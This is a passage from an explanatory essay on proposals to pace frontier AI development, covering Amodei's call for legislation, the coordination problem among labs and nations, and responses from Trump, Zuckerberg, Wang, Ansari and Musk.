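By November Amodei was asking for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five elements for it: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on the speed of AI development, and measures to pace the frontier more generally. The speed limits are meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Amodei added that Anthropic had already taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily.

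A law could take the place of the missing contract. Companies that feared being overtaken would no longer have to trust each other, because the same limit would bind them all and a court could enforce it. The law would not bind companies abroad, so governments would face the same problem with each other. Amodei had also argued in September that laws take time while AI advances quickly, so companies should work on common standards in parallel.

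He expects Anthropic to hold to its own standards for reasons beyond the fear that others will stop. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company that adopts a responsible practice attracts better staff, and its rivals copy the practice to compete for them. In the running example, a player loses a net 5 cents on a chip he gives. If recruits and customers rewarded him with 6 cents, he would give the chip regardless of what the others did. Such rewards may explain why a company would give evaluators access, but they are much less likely to make up for falling months behind.

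thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic leads this race by building ever more powerful AI, and so draws its rivals into that race as well. He also considers Anthropic's standard of safety far too low. Amodei concedes part of this, writing that being ahead accelerates the whole field. He maintains that stopping altogether would be "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and because the benefits are great. He believes that it is possible to build AI safely, and says that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise.

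### Those who see no need to slow down

Trump rejected Amodei's call in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto reports. In Shenzhen two months later, he opposed any international rules that would "control or stifle" the technology, which he called almost completely good, with some bad elements that people had to watch. If he is right about how much winning matters and how small the danger is, a slowdown would do more harm than good overall. Dividing it into smaller steps would not change that, because smaller steps overcome free riding on a worthwhile project but don't resolve disagreement about whether the project is worthwhile.

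Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied in September that the industry did not need to slow down together. ETV Bharat, an Indian news outlet, reported that he pointed to Meta's decision to delay its Muse model over safety and security concerns. His example supports the view that a company will hold back a dangerous product in its own interest, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when they paused. But self-interest is enough only if the company would suffer most of the harm itself, and a disaster on the scale that Amodei fears would mostly harm others.

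Opinions within Meta differ. On 22 November its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that it was hard to imagine people staying in control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are, and that researchers would have to change course. The US congresswoman Yassamin Ansari shared his essay and called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, measures that go well beyond anything the companies have offered.

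Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes the Grok models, endorsed Amodei's call. But *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, in Outlook India, reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could choose to keep new capabilities from the public. Rivals could observe such restraint without evaluators, because they can see what a company sells. But a company that withheld its best model could still use it to build the next one, which is the development Amodei most wants to slow.
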